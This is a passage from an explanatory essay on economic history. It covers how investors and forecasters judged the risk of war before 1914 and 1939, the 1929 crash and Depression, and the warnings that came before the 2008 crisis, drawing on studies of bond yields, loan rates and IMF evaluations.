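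London's large deposit banks now demanded repayment of their heavy loans to stockbrokers and bill dealers, which forced more sales and pushed prices down further. The banks also began paying out deposits in £5 notes, which were too large for everyday use, so hundreds of people queued at the Bank of England to change them for gold sovereigns. The Bank paid out £6 million in gold in three days.

The government and the Bank of England improvised a rescue. The Bank raised its interest rate from 3 percent to 10 percent. Ministers extended the August bank holiday by three days, let debtors postpone most payments and printed low-value notes to replace gold coins. Under a Treasury guarantee, the Bank then offered to buy almost any bill from before the war, and by early September it held £133 million of them, nearly 40 percent of the market. No major bank failed. Roberts still calls this the most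 severe systemic crisis London has ever had, and counts some 50 countries that suffered bank runs and share slumps. The crisis is largely forgotten because the war began in the middle of it.

The panic is stronger evidence than the steady prices before it that the war surprised investors. If they had expected a war, brokers would have borrowed less and banks would have held more gold. Ferguson found almost no sign that financiers had thought about such an emergency, apart from arguments over the size of the gold reserves.

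It also makes the last row of the yield table misleading. Consols fell about 6 percent in price in the final week, more than German, Russian or Austrian bonds did, so the risk premium on all three shrank just as war was becoming almost certain. Investors were probably selling whatever they could, and consols, the safest bonds in the world, were the easiest to sell. Prices that week reflected the need for cash more than opinions of Russia's or Germany's chances.

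### Was the war improbable, then?

The war surprised investors in the City of London. Ferguson takes this as a sign that it cannot have been very probable beforehand, and so thinks most traditional explanations of the war are fatally flawed.

Ferguson's evidence shows that war looked unlikely to people who had only public information, at least until the middle of July 1914. The decisions that made war likely that month were secret, so a broker in London could not act on them. An official in Vienna who had seen the draft ultimatum would have given much higher odds of war than the broker, and with better reason. Historians who trace the war to rearmament or to Austrian fears of Serbia could be right even if investors missed those causes.

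There are also several explanations for calm prices that don't assume investors had judged the danger to be small. One is that a great deal of money was available to invest. Ferguson (2005), in *The Paradox of Diminishing Risk (Perception) in a Dangerous World*, describes how new savings banks put small savers' deposits into bonds, while gold production rose and banks lent more against their reserves. With so many buyers, yields would have been low even if some investors were worried. This explains the general level of prices well. It explains less well why bad news failed to move them, unless buyers with spare cash bought whatever the worried investors sold.

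In his 2006 article, Ferguson prefers a different explanation, that bond markets had become more separate from one another. Savings banks kept most of their money at home, often because the law required it. If Germans held most German bonds and kept them through every crisis, English investors' worries about Germany had little effect on the price. But Ferguson admits that this can't explain why London was so slow to see the danger in 1914. German investors knew at least as much about the Kaiser's government as the English did, and they were not selling German bonds in early July either.

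Commentators had warned that a major war would hurt bonds, which counts against the idea that investors expected little harm. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, an early draft of the article, quotes *The Economist* predicting in 1885 that a great war would cause heavy falls in European government bonds and mean "little else than bankruptcy" for Russia. Only a minority of writers disagreed over the next thirty years. On July 22, 1914, a Russian diplomat in Berlin warned a German colleague that German investors would pay for Austria's policy with their own securities.

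Investors' behaviour after the war began suggests they were less gloomy than the commentators. A few people kept trading bonds in the street while the exchanges were shut. By the end of 1914 Russian bonds had lost 8.8 percent, consols 9.3 percent, French bonds 13.2 percent and Austrian bonds 23 percent. After five months of war between the great powers, all these falls except Austria's were far smaller than Bloch had predicted. Buyers evidently still expected most governments to pay, and Russia did not default until February 1918. Some expected a short war, an illusion that Ferguson thinks was more common among financiers than among soldiers. Holden inferred that Germany's planners expected the war to end within six months, because the country's new war banks made most of their loans for that term.

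These prices come from scattered trades, and some holders may have kept their bonds out of patriotism. But they matter because the effect of war risk on yields depends on how much investors expected to lose. If investors thought a great war would cost them only a tenth of their money, even a 2 percent chance of war each year would have added just 0.2 percentage points to a yield. That is too little to distinguish from the other things that move bond prices. Calm prices before 1914 are therefore compatible with investors thinking war fairly likely, provided they expected to keep most of their money. This seems the best of the rival explanations, though I would be surprised if it were complete, since it cannot account for the panic at the end of July.

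Keynes argued in 1937 that nobody can calculate the chance of a European war. He thought that people in such cases treat the present as a guide to the future, assume that current prices already reflect the prospects correctly, and copy the majority. If investors in 1914 did this, each was reassured by prices that the others had set in the same way.

Ferguson accepts much of this and treats the war as a case of uncertainty, in which people knew that it could happen but couldn't attach a probability to it. That is hard to reconcile with his other claim, because if investors couldn't judge the probability, their calm is no evidence that it was low. But Keynes probably overstated the problem. Investors who couldn't have put a figure on the chance of war still recognised, within a day or two of the ultimatum, that it had risen.

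### Investors nearer the fighting

Not all investors were calm before 1914. Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, asked whether falling bond prices before the war were a sign that investors expected further conflict. Their study of government bonds and the Ottoman Empire uses tests for structural breaks, which are dates at which a series of prices begins to behave differently. The results suggest that investors began to anticipate major wars because regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans had created uncertainty.

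This is a limited exception to Ferguson's picture. The Ottoman Empire lost territory in wars with Italy in 1911 and 1912 and then with the Balkan states, so its bondholders had good reason to sell even if they never considered Germany or France. Hanedar and colleagues stress that such upheavals were hard to foresee and affected the world's markets unevenly. The Economic History Society's *Ottoman stock returns during the Turco-Italian and Balkan Wars of 1910-1914* reports that in Istanbul only three of ten company shares reacted to the war with Italy, and only slightly, while government bonds responded more. Investors seem to have feared more for the state's finances than for business.

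Shareholders in Brussels were also sensitive to war. In *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior*, Verdickt (2020) built two measures of war news and compared them with activity on the Brussels exchange before 1914. When newspapers carried more war news, share prices fell, companies put off going public, and managers cut dividends, apparently to build up reserves. Prices tended to recover if the threat passed but kept drifting down if war began. Distance from the fighting also mattered, which may partly explain why London looked so calm.

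Because prices recovered after the war scares before 1914, an investor who sold at each alarm would usually have sold at a low price and done worse than one who held on. By July 1914, people who ignored war scares had profited from doing so for years.

### What investors had learned by 1939

Prices moved earlier in the run-up to the Second World War than they had in 1914. German bonds fell from 1933 and French bonds from 1935. Polish bonds began to swing unusually widely in the spring of 1936, and Czech bonds in the spring of 1938. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936, and the pound slid against the dollar from February 1938 to March 1939. When Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia at Munich in September 1938, markets recovered little more than they had lost in the previous week's panic. That October, *The Economist*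 recalled that the City had been "caught utterly unprepared" in 1914, but thought that few people there had failed to see a strong possibility of war in recent weeks.

Ferguson argues that investors had learned from experience. Nobody trading in 1914 had lived through a war involving all the great powers, since the last one had ended in 1815, but many investors in 1938 had seen inflation and default destroy the value of European bonds during their careers. He suggests, more tentatively, that the memory of a world war stops affecting investors after about 25 years. In a comment published with his paper, the economist Barry Eichengreen pointed to a similar theory called disaster myopia, which holds that lenders take a danger less seriously the longer it has been since it last occurred. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious bank loses business to its rivals.

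Memory can't be the only difference, though. Investors in 1938 had far more public evidence of danger than those in June 1914, because Hitler had brought back conscription, sent troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria, all in open breach of treaties. Hélène Rey, another economist who commented on the paper, objected that Ferguson has only four cases, the two world wars, Korea and Cuba, and that each shows something different. Her objection seems right about the 25-year figure. The simpler claim, that people who have recently lost money in a war are quicker to sell when another threatens, needs less evidence and is easier to believe.

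The lesson investors drew from the First World War also turned out to be too specific. American shares and gold had done well for British investors during that war, so cautious ones moved into both in 1938. Between September 1939 and May 1945, British shares rose 63 percent, while the Dow Jones index, measured in pounds, rose 6 percent.

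## What did forecasters, lenders and brokers expect in 1929?

In 1929, a good many people expected share prices to fall, including some with money at stake, but very few expected the Depression. Americans who bought shares that year were relying on eight years of rising prices and profits. Most of them lost far more than the British investors who moved into American shares in 1938 based on how those shares had done in the previous war. The stock market crashed in October 1929, and the economy sank into the Depression over the next three years. The best-known professional forecasters went on predicting recovery well into 1931.

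### Why high prices seemed reasonable

Irving Fisher, a Yale economist with a syndicated newspaper column, was the most prominent optimist. On September 2, 1929, the day before the Dow peaked, he wrote that alarm over share prices seemed unjustified because dividends had been rising and would probably rise much further. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) reprints this column and many later ones. On October 22, two days before the crash began, a *New York Times* headline read "Fisher says prices of stocks are low" (McGrattan and Prescott). Fisher had cited strong earnings, fewer labour disputes and heavy investment in research. He also invested on this view, making about $10 million in the boom and losing $11 million afterwards.

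Fisher's most famous remark, that shares had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau", has an uncertain origin. Klein (2001), in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*, notes that the only source anyone had given was a satirical 1931 collection, whose compiler named sources for most quotations but not this one. Latson (2014) traces it to the *New York Times* and places it at the market's peak in early September, while other writers date it to October. The remark matches what Fisher was writing. On December 30, 1929, after the crash, he was still describing a "warrantable high new plateau".

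Many investors had a theory to support buying shares. In 1924 Edgar Lawrence Smith published a short book comparing portfolios of ten shares with portfolios of bonds since 1866. Shares had earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than bonds. By Smith's most optimistic measure, an investor who held them for more than four years had hardly ever lost capital. Kabiri (2013) argues in *“Theory anchors” explain the 1920s NYSE Bubble* that investors drew the wrong lesson from this. He argues that shares had paid more because their risk kept prices low, and that this advantage disappeared once buyers bid prices up. Between 1927 and 1929 the price of a typical share rose from 18 to 33 times its yearly dividend. By Kabiri's estimate, the extra return that buyers could expect over government bonds fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to slightly below zero.

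When Keynes reviewed Smith's book in 1925, he warned against projecting past results into the future unless one could distinguish "the broad reasons why past experience was what it was".

Officials were also confident. Herbert Hoover, as commerce secretary, had chaired a Committee on Recent Economic Changes, which published its findings in the spring of 1929, soon after he became president. The committee said that Americans had "a boundless field" before them, provided that they kept the economy in balance. The economist Wesley Mitchell, who wrote the closing review, was more careful, noting that eight years without a severe depression did not guarantee that the country would be as skilful or as lucky in future. But in a statement of September 9, 1929, reprinted in Novel Investor's *Oh Yeah?*, Hoover's new commerce secretary, Robert Lamont, said that the country had been unusually free of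 crises since 1921, largely because businessmen had more foresight.

Some economists still defend the share prices of 1929. Sirkin argues in *The Stock Market of 1929 Revisited* that it is misleading to call the period a "speculative orgy", and McGrattan and Prescott argue that shares were too cheap even at the peak. If they are right, Fisher valued companies sensibly and was then unlucky. Either way, his forecast that shares would stay high was wrong.

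### Those who warned

Paul Warburg, a banker who had helped design the Federal Reserve, gave the clearest early warning, in March 1929. In a comparison with flying that Klein quotes, Warburg said the public thought only of the art of going up and overlooked the art of coming down, which was at least as important. He warned that if speculation went unchecked, the collapse would bring on a general depression that hurt the whole country as well as the speculators. He was one of the few people to predict both the crash and the depression and to connect them.

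Anyone who sold on Warburg's advice in March 1929 missed large gains. Fisher's index of the fifty most heavily traded shares rose 37 percent between March and September. In November it was 13 percent below its March level, which vindicated Warburg, but by April 1930 it was well above that level again. He looked clearly right only after the Depression had set in.

Roger Babson's record was worse. On September 5, 1929, he said a crash would come "sooner or later", but he had also predicted crashes in 1926, 1927 and 1928, and he went on to predict a recovery in 1930. Even at their lowest in November 1929, industrial shares were 30 percent above their 1926 average, so a follower who sold at about that average had done worse than someone who held on through the crash. In September 1929 Babson correctly expected factories to close and a serious depression to follow, but he thought the Dow would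 fall by 60 to 80 points, or about a fifth from its peak of 381. It eventually fell by nearly nine-tenths.

Alexander Dana Noyes, the financial editor of the *New York Times*, warned his readers consistently through 1928 and 1929, as Klein confirmed by reading the newspaper for both years. Yet Noyes admitted in his 1938 memoirs that the severity of the slump "was not predicted, even in October 1929". This is stronger evidence than most recollections because it limits his own claim to foresight.

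The Harvard Economic Society, which sold forecasts to businessmen for $100 a year, also warned in the spring. On April 20 it predicted some recession in business and thought a long fall in share prices was possible. In the same letter it ruled out a real depression, reasoning that business was not strained and the Federal Reserve had ample resources. On May 18 it wrote that signs of recession "continue to pile up". Share prices rose all summer, and by September 21 the Society was stressing that business activity remained high. On October 19, days before the crash, it wrote that if a recession threatened serious harm, the Federal Reserve would surely lower interest rates and check it.

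Officials at the Federal Reserve were worried too, but they disagreed about what to do. In February 1929 the New York branch voted to raise the rate at which it lent to banks from 5 to 6 percent. The Board in Washington overruled it, and by Klein's account vetoed nine more attempts before approving the increase on August 9. *The Stock Market Bubble of 1929* (De Long and Shleifer, 1991) explains that officials feared a bubble followed by a bust and a recession, and kept credit tight to prevent it. Business activity peaked that summer and began to decline. Several economists think the tight credit helped cause the recession that officials had feared.

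### What lenders charged

An investor who bought shares on credit borrowed from his broker, who in turn borrowed from a bank or on the floor of the Stock Exchange, with shares as security. These brokers' loans grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on October 1, 1929. A lender gained nothing when shares rose, but he could lose money if they fell far enough. The interest he charged is therefore some evidence of how much he feared a large fall.

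Suppose that shares worth $100 secure a loan of $50. If they fall by 40 percent, the lender can sell them for $60 and recover his money. If they fall by 70 percent and the broker cannot make up the difference, the lender gets $30 and loses two-fifths of the loan. If he sees a 10 percent chance of this loss during a one-year loan and wants to earn 5 percent on average, he has to charge 10 percent interest. On a loan of $75 against the same shares, he would have to charge about 12 percent.

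Rappoport and White (1991), in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, put this reasoning into an equation. In slightly simplified form it is:

c = [r + q(b − m) / (1 − m)] / (1 − q)

- c is the interest rate on the loan.
- r is the rate that the lender would want if he feared only ordinary ups and downs.
- m is the margin, the share of the price that the borrower pays from his own money.
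- b is the share of the price that would vanish in a crash.
- q is the chance that the crash comes during the loan and the broker cannot pay.

In the example above, r is 5 percent, m is one half, b is 0.7 and q is 10 percent, so c is 10 percent. If b is smaller than the margin m, the shares still cover the loan after a crash and the lender charges only r.

Rappoport and White also found that for most of the 1920s the rate on brokers' loans moved closely with the rate on bankers' acceptances, which are bills of exchange guaranteed by a bank. In 1928 and 1929 brokers had to pay much more. By late 1929 the gap was 3.6 percentage points wider than the usual relationship between the two rates would predict. Swings in share prices could not explain this, because month-to-month volatility stayed about the same until the crash. Brokers had also raised customers' margins from about 25 percent to 40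 or 50 percent, which should have narrowed the gap. Loans for fixed terms of two months or more fell from between a fifth and a third of the total in 1926 and 1927 to under a tenth after the middle of 1928, perhaps because lenders had become less willing to commit their money for long.

Rappoport and White turned the gap into an estimate of the feared fall by assuming that share prices included a bubble, which grew at a steady rate until it burst. They searched for the growth rate, dates and value of q that best matched loan rates from 1920 to 1934. In the best fit, lenders began charging for the danger in late 1927, and the bubble grew by about 22 percent a quarter until it made up 188 of the Dow's 343 points at the end of September 1929. On this reading, lenders feared that shares might lose about half their value and return to their mid-1927 level. A later version of the calculation, which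 White (2006) summarises in *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929*, suggested a possible crash of 25 to 50 percent. The Dow ended the year at 248, 28 percent below its level at the end of September.

It is much harder to say how likely lenders thought a crash was. The best estimate of q was 2.5 percent a quarter, but q is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that a broker then fails to pay, and few brokers ever failed. If lenders expected one in twenty demands for more money to go unmet, they must have put the chance of a crash at about 50 percent in any quarter. The same calculation with monthly data gives about 9 percent a month, or roughly 25 percent over three months. Both figures would be lower if lenders also wanted extra interest for bearing risk.

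Stone, Liu and Santoni rejected this reading in *In Search of Stock Market Bubbles* (1995). They noted that a similar gap between the two rates had opened in late 1919 and 1920, when share prices were mostly falling, and they found no statistical sign that the relationship between the rates had changed in 1928 and 1929. The pattern of rates on loans that lenders could recall at any time and on fixed-term loans did not fit a bubble either. The gap also closed several weeks before October 29, the worst day of the crash.

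Their first objection is the easiest to answer. Lenders can fear a further fall when shares are already falling, and in 1920 they had good reason to. The early closing of the gap is harder to answer. If lenders charged more because they expected a crash, they should have been most anxious in early October, when loans were at a record and the Dow was already slipping. Scarce credit may explain part of the gap. The Federal Reserve Board had been pressing banks not to finance speculation, and brokers who borrowed elsewhere might have had to pay more whatever the lender thought of share prices. In his reply, *Stock Market Bubbles?*, White (1995) placed the dispute within a wider one among economists, who accept that financial markets show such puzzles but disagree about whether fads or better models of companies' value will explain them.

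Lenders probably thought shares were unusually risky, though Rappoport and White's estimate of a fall by half depends heavily on their assumptions. Yet lenders supplied nearly twice as much money in October 1929 as at the start of 1928.

### The price of a seat and the price of a fund

Brokers could see customers' orders as they arrived, so they may have known more than the public. They also traded seats on the New York Stock Exchange. A seat gave its owner the right to trade on the floor, so its value depended on future business. White estimated how seat prices had moved with share prices and trading volume between 1920 and 1927, then used that relationship to predict seat prices during the boom. The prediction for July 1929 was $675,000, but the actual price, adjusted for new seats, was $575,000. Seat prices on the smaller New York Curb Exchange were also below the prediction that year.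 White concludes that brokers had come to doubt the boom.

There are reasons to be cautious about this. In February 1929 the Exchange gave each member the right to a quarter of a new seat, which added 275 seats to the existing 1,100, so members could expect more competition for business. White replies that trading grew by more than enough to compensate, and that the shortfall disappeared soon after the crash, when doubts about the boom would have disappeared too. But his model explains only about 5 percent of the variation in monthly returns on seats from 1920 to 1927. Brokers also paid $125,000 for each quarter-seat in late September and early October, which made a whole seat more expensive, after inflation, than at any later time.

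White's evidence on who was trading seats is more suggestive. J. P. Morgan sold his quarter-seat on September 26, and John D. Rockefeller sold his on October 3, three weeks before the crash. Neither left any explanation, and the sum was trivial for both. Newspapers reported that many of the buyers were young and new to the floor. One was a 22-year-old telephone clerk whose employer had given him a seat as a reward. Perhaps experienced members were selling to people who had never seen a bad market, though nobody has compiled figures on the buyers' ages. Seat prices did not help to predict share prices.

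Ordinary investors were far more hopeful, as the prices of closed-end funds show. A closed-end fund is a company that owns shares in other companies and sells its own shares to the public. Anyone who knows what it holds can use market prices to work out what it is worth. De Long and Shleifer found that the median established fund sold for 37 percent more than its holdings were worth in the first quarter of 1929 and 47 percent more in the third, even though buyers could have bought the same shares themselves. By December the median fund sold for 8 percent less than its holdings were worth. Since the Second World War, such funds have usually sold at a discount.

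On September 21, *The Magazine of Wall Street* defended these premiums, advising readers that a fund with an excellent record might deserve a price 150 to 200 percent above the value of its holdings because of its managers' skill. Promoters responded to the high premiums by creating new funds, and issued about $1 billion of their shares in August and September alone. The investment bank Goldman Sachs set up a fund that held shares in a second fund, Shenandoah, which held shares in a third, Blue Ridge. At the median premium, an investor buying through three such layers would have paid more than three dollars for each dollar of ordinary shares. After the crash, investigators asked Sidney Weinberg, a partner in the bank, why it had formed so many funds so quickly, and he said that people wanted them.

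De Long and Shleifer used the premiums to estimate how overpriced the whole market was. They took a 15 percent discount as normal, so the 45 percent premium in July 1929 was 60 points too high. They found that when the premium rose by one point, share prices tended to rise by about half a percent more than dividends could justify. This implies that the market was about 30 percent too high. Under other assumptions about what shares were worth, the same method gives 45 or 80 percent. Few funds published their holdings before the crash, so the sample is small, and De Long and Shleifer call the estimate crude. But the change from large premiums to discounts within a few months is hard to explain without a change in investors' mood.

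### Harvard and Yale after the crash

After the crash, forecasters had to judge whether a depression would follow. The table compares what Harvard and Fisher wrote with a modern index of industrial production, which they did not have.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Production that month (June 1929 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2, 1929 | Harvard | The recession will not lead to a depression. | 93 |
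| December 21, 1929 | Harvard | Business will recover in the spring, and 1930 will be at least fairly good. | 89 |
| January 20, 1930 | Fisher | The worst may be over by next month. | 89 |
| May 19, 1930 | Fisher | Compared with 1920–21, this is a thunder-shower beside a tornado. | 85 |
| August 20, 1930 | Harvard | Recovery will not be long delayed. | 77 |
| February 23, 1931 | Fisher | The industrial giant is conscious again and trying to stand. | 70 |
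| June 30, 1931 | Harvard | Improvement is already under way. | 70 |
| October 17, 1931 | Fisher | September should prove to be the low point. | 60 |
| December 19, 1931 | Harvard | There are no adequate grounds yet for forecasting a revival. | 59 |

Production kept falling until July 1932, when the index reached 47.

The comparison with the 1920–21 slump explains much of this optimism. Production had fallen by a third in little more than a year, then regained nearly all of the loss within eighteen months. That was the only severe downturn in the data both services were using. By the same index, production did not fall further than it had in 1920–21 until August 1931, so for almost two years forecasters could truthfully say that the country had recovered from worse. The length of the decline was the warning sign, but it was easier to explain away than a deeper fall would have been.

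James Tobin, an economist who studied at Harvard, recalled a story he had heard from William Crum, a professor there. Crum told him that in the summer of 1929 a statistical assistant at the forecasting service saw signs of a sharp downturn in its charts. Crum saw nothing in current business to justify the alarm and feared that a gloomy forecast might itself do damage, so he suppressed it. Because this account is second-hand, Fair and colleagues went back to the data.

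Harvard's forecasters followed three curves. The A curve tracked speculation, mainly through share prices, the B curve tracked business, and the C curve tracked interest rates. They expected a fall in A to lead to a fall in B six to twelve months later. They had designed the system using prewar data, which is why it appeared to work so well for those years. The A curve fell by ten percent between March and June 1929, which could have alarmed the forecasters. Fisher's index of share prices did not fall in those months, and Fair and colleagues suspect that the drop was a quirk of Harvard's method. By September the A curve had reached a new high.

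They then asked whether modern statistics would have done better with the same information. Using data only up to June 1929, they estimated how each series had usually moved in response to its own recent past and to the others. They used those equations to predict the next month, fed that prediction back in to predict the month after, and continued for two years. They repeated this with later cut-off dates, so that each forecast used only what a forecaster could have known. The results below come from one of their versions and show the predicted change in industrial production over the two years after each cut-off.

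| Data up to | Forecast from Harvard's data | Forecast from Fisher's data | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1929 | down 15 percent | up 22 percent | down 30 percent |
| September 1929 | up 18 percent | up 24 percent | down 37 percent |
| November 1929 | up 11 percent | down 1 percent | down 36 percent |

The June forecast from Harvard's data gives Crum's story some support, but it predicted only half the actual fall and had reversed by September. The other versions predicted anything from moderate decline to growth. Fair and colleagues concluded that both services were systematically too optimistic, but that nothing in the data showed their optimism to be unwarranted. In these series, falls in production had tended to be permanent but not to cause further falls, so after each bad month the equations predicted that the economy would start growing again from its new, lower level. The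 two services' written forecasts were much the same.

This shows that Harvard and Fisher didn't misread their own figures, but not that nobody could have predicted the Depression. The equations were based almost entirely on data from the 1920s, a decade with one short slump, and an equation fitted to such a period will nearly always predict that a downturn will end soon. A forecaster who had studied older panics or the debts of banks and households might have had more reason to worry.

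Other evidence suggests people were slow to learn during the slump. Klug, Landon-Lane and White (2005), in *How Could Everyone Have Been So Wrong?*, studied railway customers' forecasts of their own shipments. The size of the Depression surprised the customers, and simple statistical models of past shipments would have made much smaller errors. Mathy and Stekler (2017), in *Expectations and forecasting during the Great Depression*, turned comments by the business press and Federal Reserve Board analysts into numbers and compared them with what happened. The commentators judged the current state of the economy accurately but were persistently too optimistic about what came next. Mathy and Zhao (2025), in *Could Diffusion Indexes Have Forecasted the Great Depression?*, tested indexes that count how many parts of the economy are growing. These detected turning points fairly well as they happened,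 but forecasting one in advance remained difficult.

### Did people expect prices to keep falling?

Consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Economists disagree about whether people expected this, which affects how they explain the Depression. Suppose a firm borrows $100 for a year at 5 percent and prices fall by 10 percent. The $105 it repays will buy what nearly $117 bought when it took out the loan, so the real cost of the loan is almost 17 percent. A firm will not borrow to build a factory if it expects this, but otherwise it may borrow and then be unable to repay its debts.

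James Hamilton argued in 1987 that the deflation was largely unexpected, based on futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for goods to be delivered later. If traders had expected wheat or cotton to become much cheaper, they would have agreed to pay much less for later delivery than for immediate delivery, but their contracts showed little sign of this. In 1992 he estimated how commodity prices were related to prices in general, and concluded that in the first year of the Depression people had expected only a small fraction of the deflation.

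Stephen Cecchetti reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Between the wars, a fall in prices tended to be followed by another fall, so anyone who assumed that recent trends would continue would have expected more deflation. But Cecchetti's argument is about what people could have worked out, whereas Hamilton's is about what traders actually paid, and people can fail to use a rule that would have served them well, as the railway customers did. Daniel Nelson's reading of the business press, published in 1991, suggests that both were partly right. Until the middle of 1930 most commentators expected only mild deflation. After that they expected much more, and some thought that prices might return to their level before the First World War.

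In a companion paper, *Was the Deflation of the Depression Anticipated?*, Mathy and Stekler (2017) tried to infer price expectations from what the press said about future output. The press kept predicting recovery, which seems to support Hamilton's view, at least for the early months. It would be odd to expect business to boom while prices collapsed, unless one thought prices had been too high.

### Which part each group foresaw

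Lenders anticipated the crash better than forecasters or brokers did. Their rates suggest that they saw the danger nearly two years early and had some idea of its size, although they were wrong, or at least inconsistent, about its timing. They probably did not foresee the Depression. Rappoport and White point out that expecting a general collapse of business should have raised the rate on bankers' acceptances too, but that rate rose less than the rate on brokers' loans. After the crash, J. P. Morgan's firm cut the margin it required from 40 to 25 percent because it believed lower share prices had made lending safer.

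Brokers may have shared the lenders' doubts, but the evidence from seat prices is too weak to be sure. Buyers of closed-end funds foresaw neither the crash nor the Depression. Harvard's forecasters expected a mild recession and saw that shares might fall, but played down both risks as the market rose. Warburg and Babson predicted a crash and a depression, and deserve credit for connecting the two. But Babson had made similar predictions for years, and neither man gave a usable date. None of these warnings included the bank failures that, according to Richardson and colleagues, turned the recession into the Depression. Harvard's letters had treated the strength of the credit system as the main reason not to worry.

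## Who warned before the crisis of 2008, and what did they warn of?

Many of the economists who shaped policy in the 2000s had studied the Depression, and some believed they knew how to prevent another. In January 2003 Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate, told the American Economic Association that economists had solved the problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes". Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, had made his name explaining how bank failures deepened the Depression. In a 2004 speech on the Great Moderation, he noted that the variability of quarterly output growth had fallen by half since the mid-1980s, and that of inflation by about two-thirds. He considered changes in the structure of the economy, better policy and good luck as explanations, and thought monetary policy deserved much of the credit. That made him optimistic, because good policy could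 continue while luck might run out.

Bernanke's figures were accurate, but they measured ordinary ups and downs and could not show whether households and banks were taking on debts that would matter only in a severe downturn. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until January 2006, was also confident. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) quotes him telling Congress in February 2005 that he did not expect a housing collapse, though prices might fall somewhat. That October he said that new financial products, by spreading risk, had made the financial system more resilient than it had been 25 years earlier.

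The Fed publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after five years. They show much the same confidence in private, which suggests that Fed officials believed what they were telling the public. In March 2006, at his first meeting as chairman, Bernanke thought that housing was unlikely to derail growth, though Susan Bies, another governor, worried that year that mortgages sold to investors carried more risk than the buyers realised. On August 7, 2007, the committee left its interest rate at 5.25 percent and named inflation as its main concern. William Dudley of the New York Fed reported that nothing looked imminent at Bear Stearns, an investment bank, or Countrywide, a mortgage lender, although both had worried investors. Two days later the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds, and the European Central Bank put €95 billion into the money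 market.

Private economists were just as calm. In November 2007, a month before the recession officially began, forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters expected growth of about 2.5 percent in 2008 and gave only about a 3 percent chance that output would be lower than in 2007. The full-year figure understates their error. Output for 2008 as a whole was roughly level with 2007, but it was falling fast by the end of the year, and 2009 was much worse.

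### What the IMF told its members

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly examines its member countries' finances and is supposed to warn them of economic dangers. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the Fund's managers, assessed how well the Fund had done this from 2004 to 2007. It drew on published and confidential documents and on interviews with staff, directors and national officials. The report asked whether the Fund had spotted the weaknesses that made a crisis possible and whether it had told anyone about them. It considered it unreasonable to expect the Fund to have predicted the crisis itself.

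The International Monetary Fund had spotted some of the risks. In its twice-yearly Global Financial Stability Report, it mentioned investors' complacency, high asset prices and complex products that might be hard to sell in a panic. But it described these risks in general terms, did not estimate how large the losses might be, and put them under headlines that the system was sound. Officials who received such reports complained of a "laundry list" of risks with no indication of which mattered most. The Fund's other main report, the World Economic Outlook, was more cheerful, and the Fund's managers relied mostly on that one in public.

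The Fund was especially reassuring about the United States. In 2006 its staff attributed the spread of exotic mortgages, some of which let borrowers pay only the interest or even less, to lenders' better data and more refined tools. They did not analyse subprime lending until their report of July 2007, more than six months after the trouble surfaced. Even then they called the main banks sound, described systemic risks as low and expected "a soft landing of the U.S. economy". In a February 2006 review of Britain, the Fund noted that banks were relying more on borrowing from other institutions and making more subprime loans, but still concluded that the British banking system was among the strongest in the rich world. In September 2007 the Bank of England had to rescue Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and the government nationalised it five months later.

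The Fund also encouraged other countries to follow the American and British example. In 2007 its staff noted that conservative Canadian banks earned much less on their assets than American ones, and they wanted German banks to innovate more. Some of the rules that the staff saw as obstacles helped protect these countries when the crisis came. The Fund had learned from the crises of the 1990s and clearly warned many emerging economies about credit booms and heavy foreign borrowing, but it left rich countries out of the exercise it used to rank such dangers.

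In August 2007, when credit markets seized up, the Fund's managers still called the global outlook "very favorable". They became more cautious that October, and in April 2008 the Fund estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, a figure that senior officials in some rich countries thought alarmist. But in the summer of 2008 the managers said that the United States had avoided a hard landing and that the worst news was over. In July, about two months before Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, staff told the executive board that the risk of an extreme financial event had eased.

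The evaluators named several causes:

- Groupthink: most of the staff were macroeconomists with similar training, who assumed that markets would discipline banks.
- Intellectual capture, meaning that the staff had adopted the views of the officials they were meant to assess. They were sometimes in awe of the Fed's reputation and expertise.
- A belief that a major financial crisis was unlikely in a large rich country, although Japan had suffered one in the 1990s.
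- Incentives to conform. Senior staff said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for sharing a mistaken consensus.

Much of the evidence for the last cause comes from what staff said after the crisis, so hindsight bias may have affected it. But documents from the time show that doubts existed. In the spring of 2005 a member of the executive board called the staff's favourable assessment "the calm before the storm". In 2006 a team of the Fund's own financial experts described how losses on mortgage securities might spread between institutions, but nobody followed it up. The Fund later produced its $1 trillion estimate without access to any new information, so lack of data was not the main obstacle.

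Political pressure is harder to judge. The evaluators found that American officials had put no overt pressure on the staff to change their message. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, argued on VoxEU that American influence worked less visibly, through shared ideas, and pointed out that the United States had repeatedly refused a full assessment of its financial sector. That refusal probably mattered less than it seems, because Britain did undergo such an assessment and the Fund found little wrong. A panel of ten outside advisers, whose views the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2010) published, described "complete intellectual capture". One of them, William White, had issued warnings himself and had some reason to take a harsh view. According to IMF (2011), the Fund's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, accepted the main criticism and said the Fund had not warned early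 or pointedly enough.

### The dollar crisis that did not come

The IMF expected a different kind of trouble. By 2006 Americans were spending about 6 percent more than their country produced, and foreigners covered the difference by buying American bonds and other assets. The IMF feared that they would suddenly stop. The dollar would then plunge, American interest rates would jump, and a global recession could follow.

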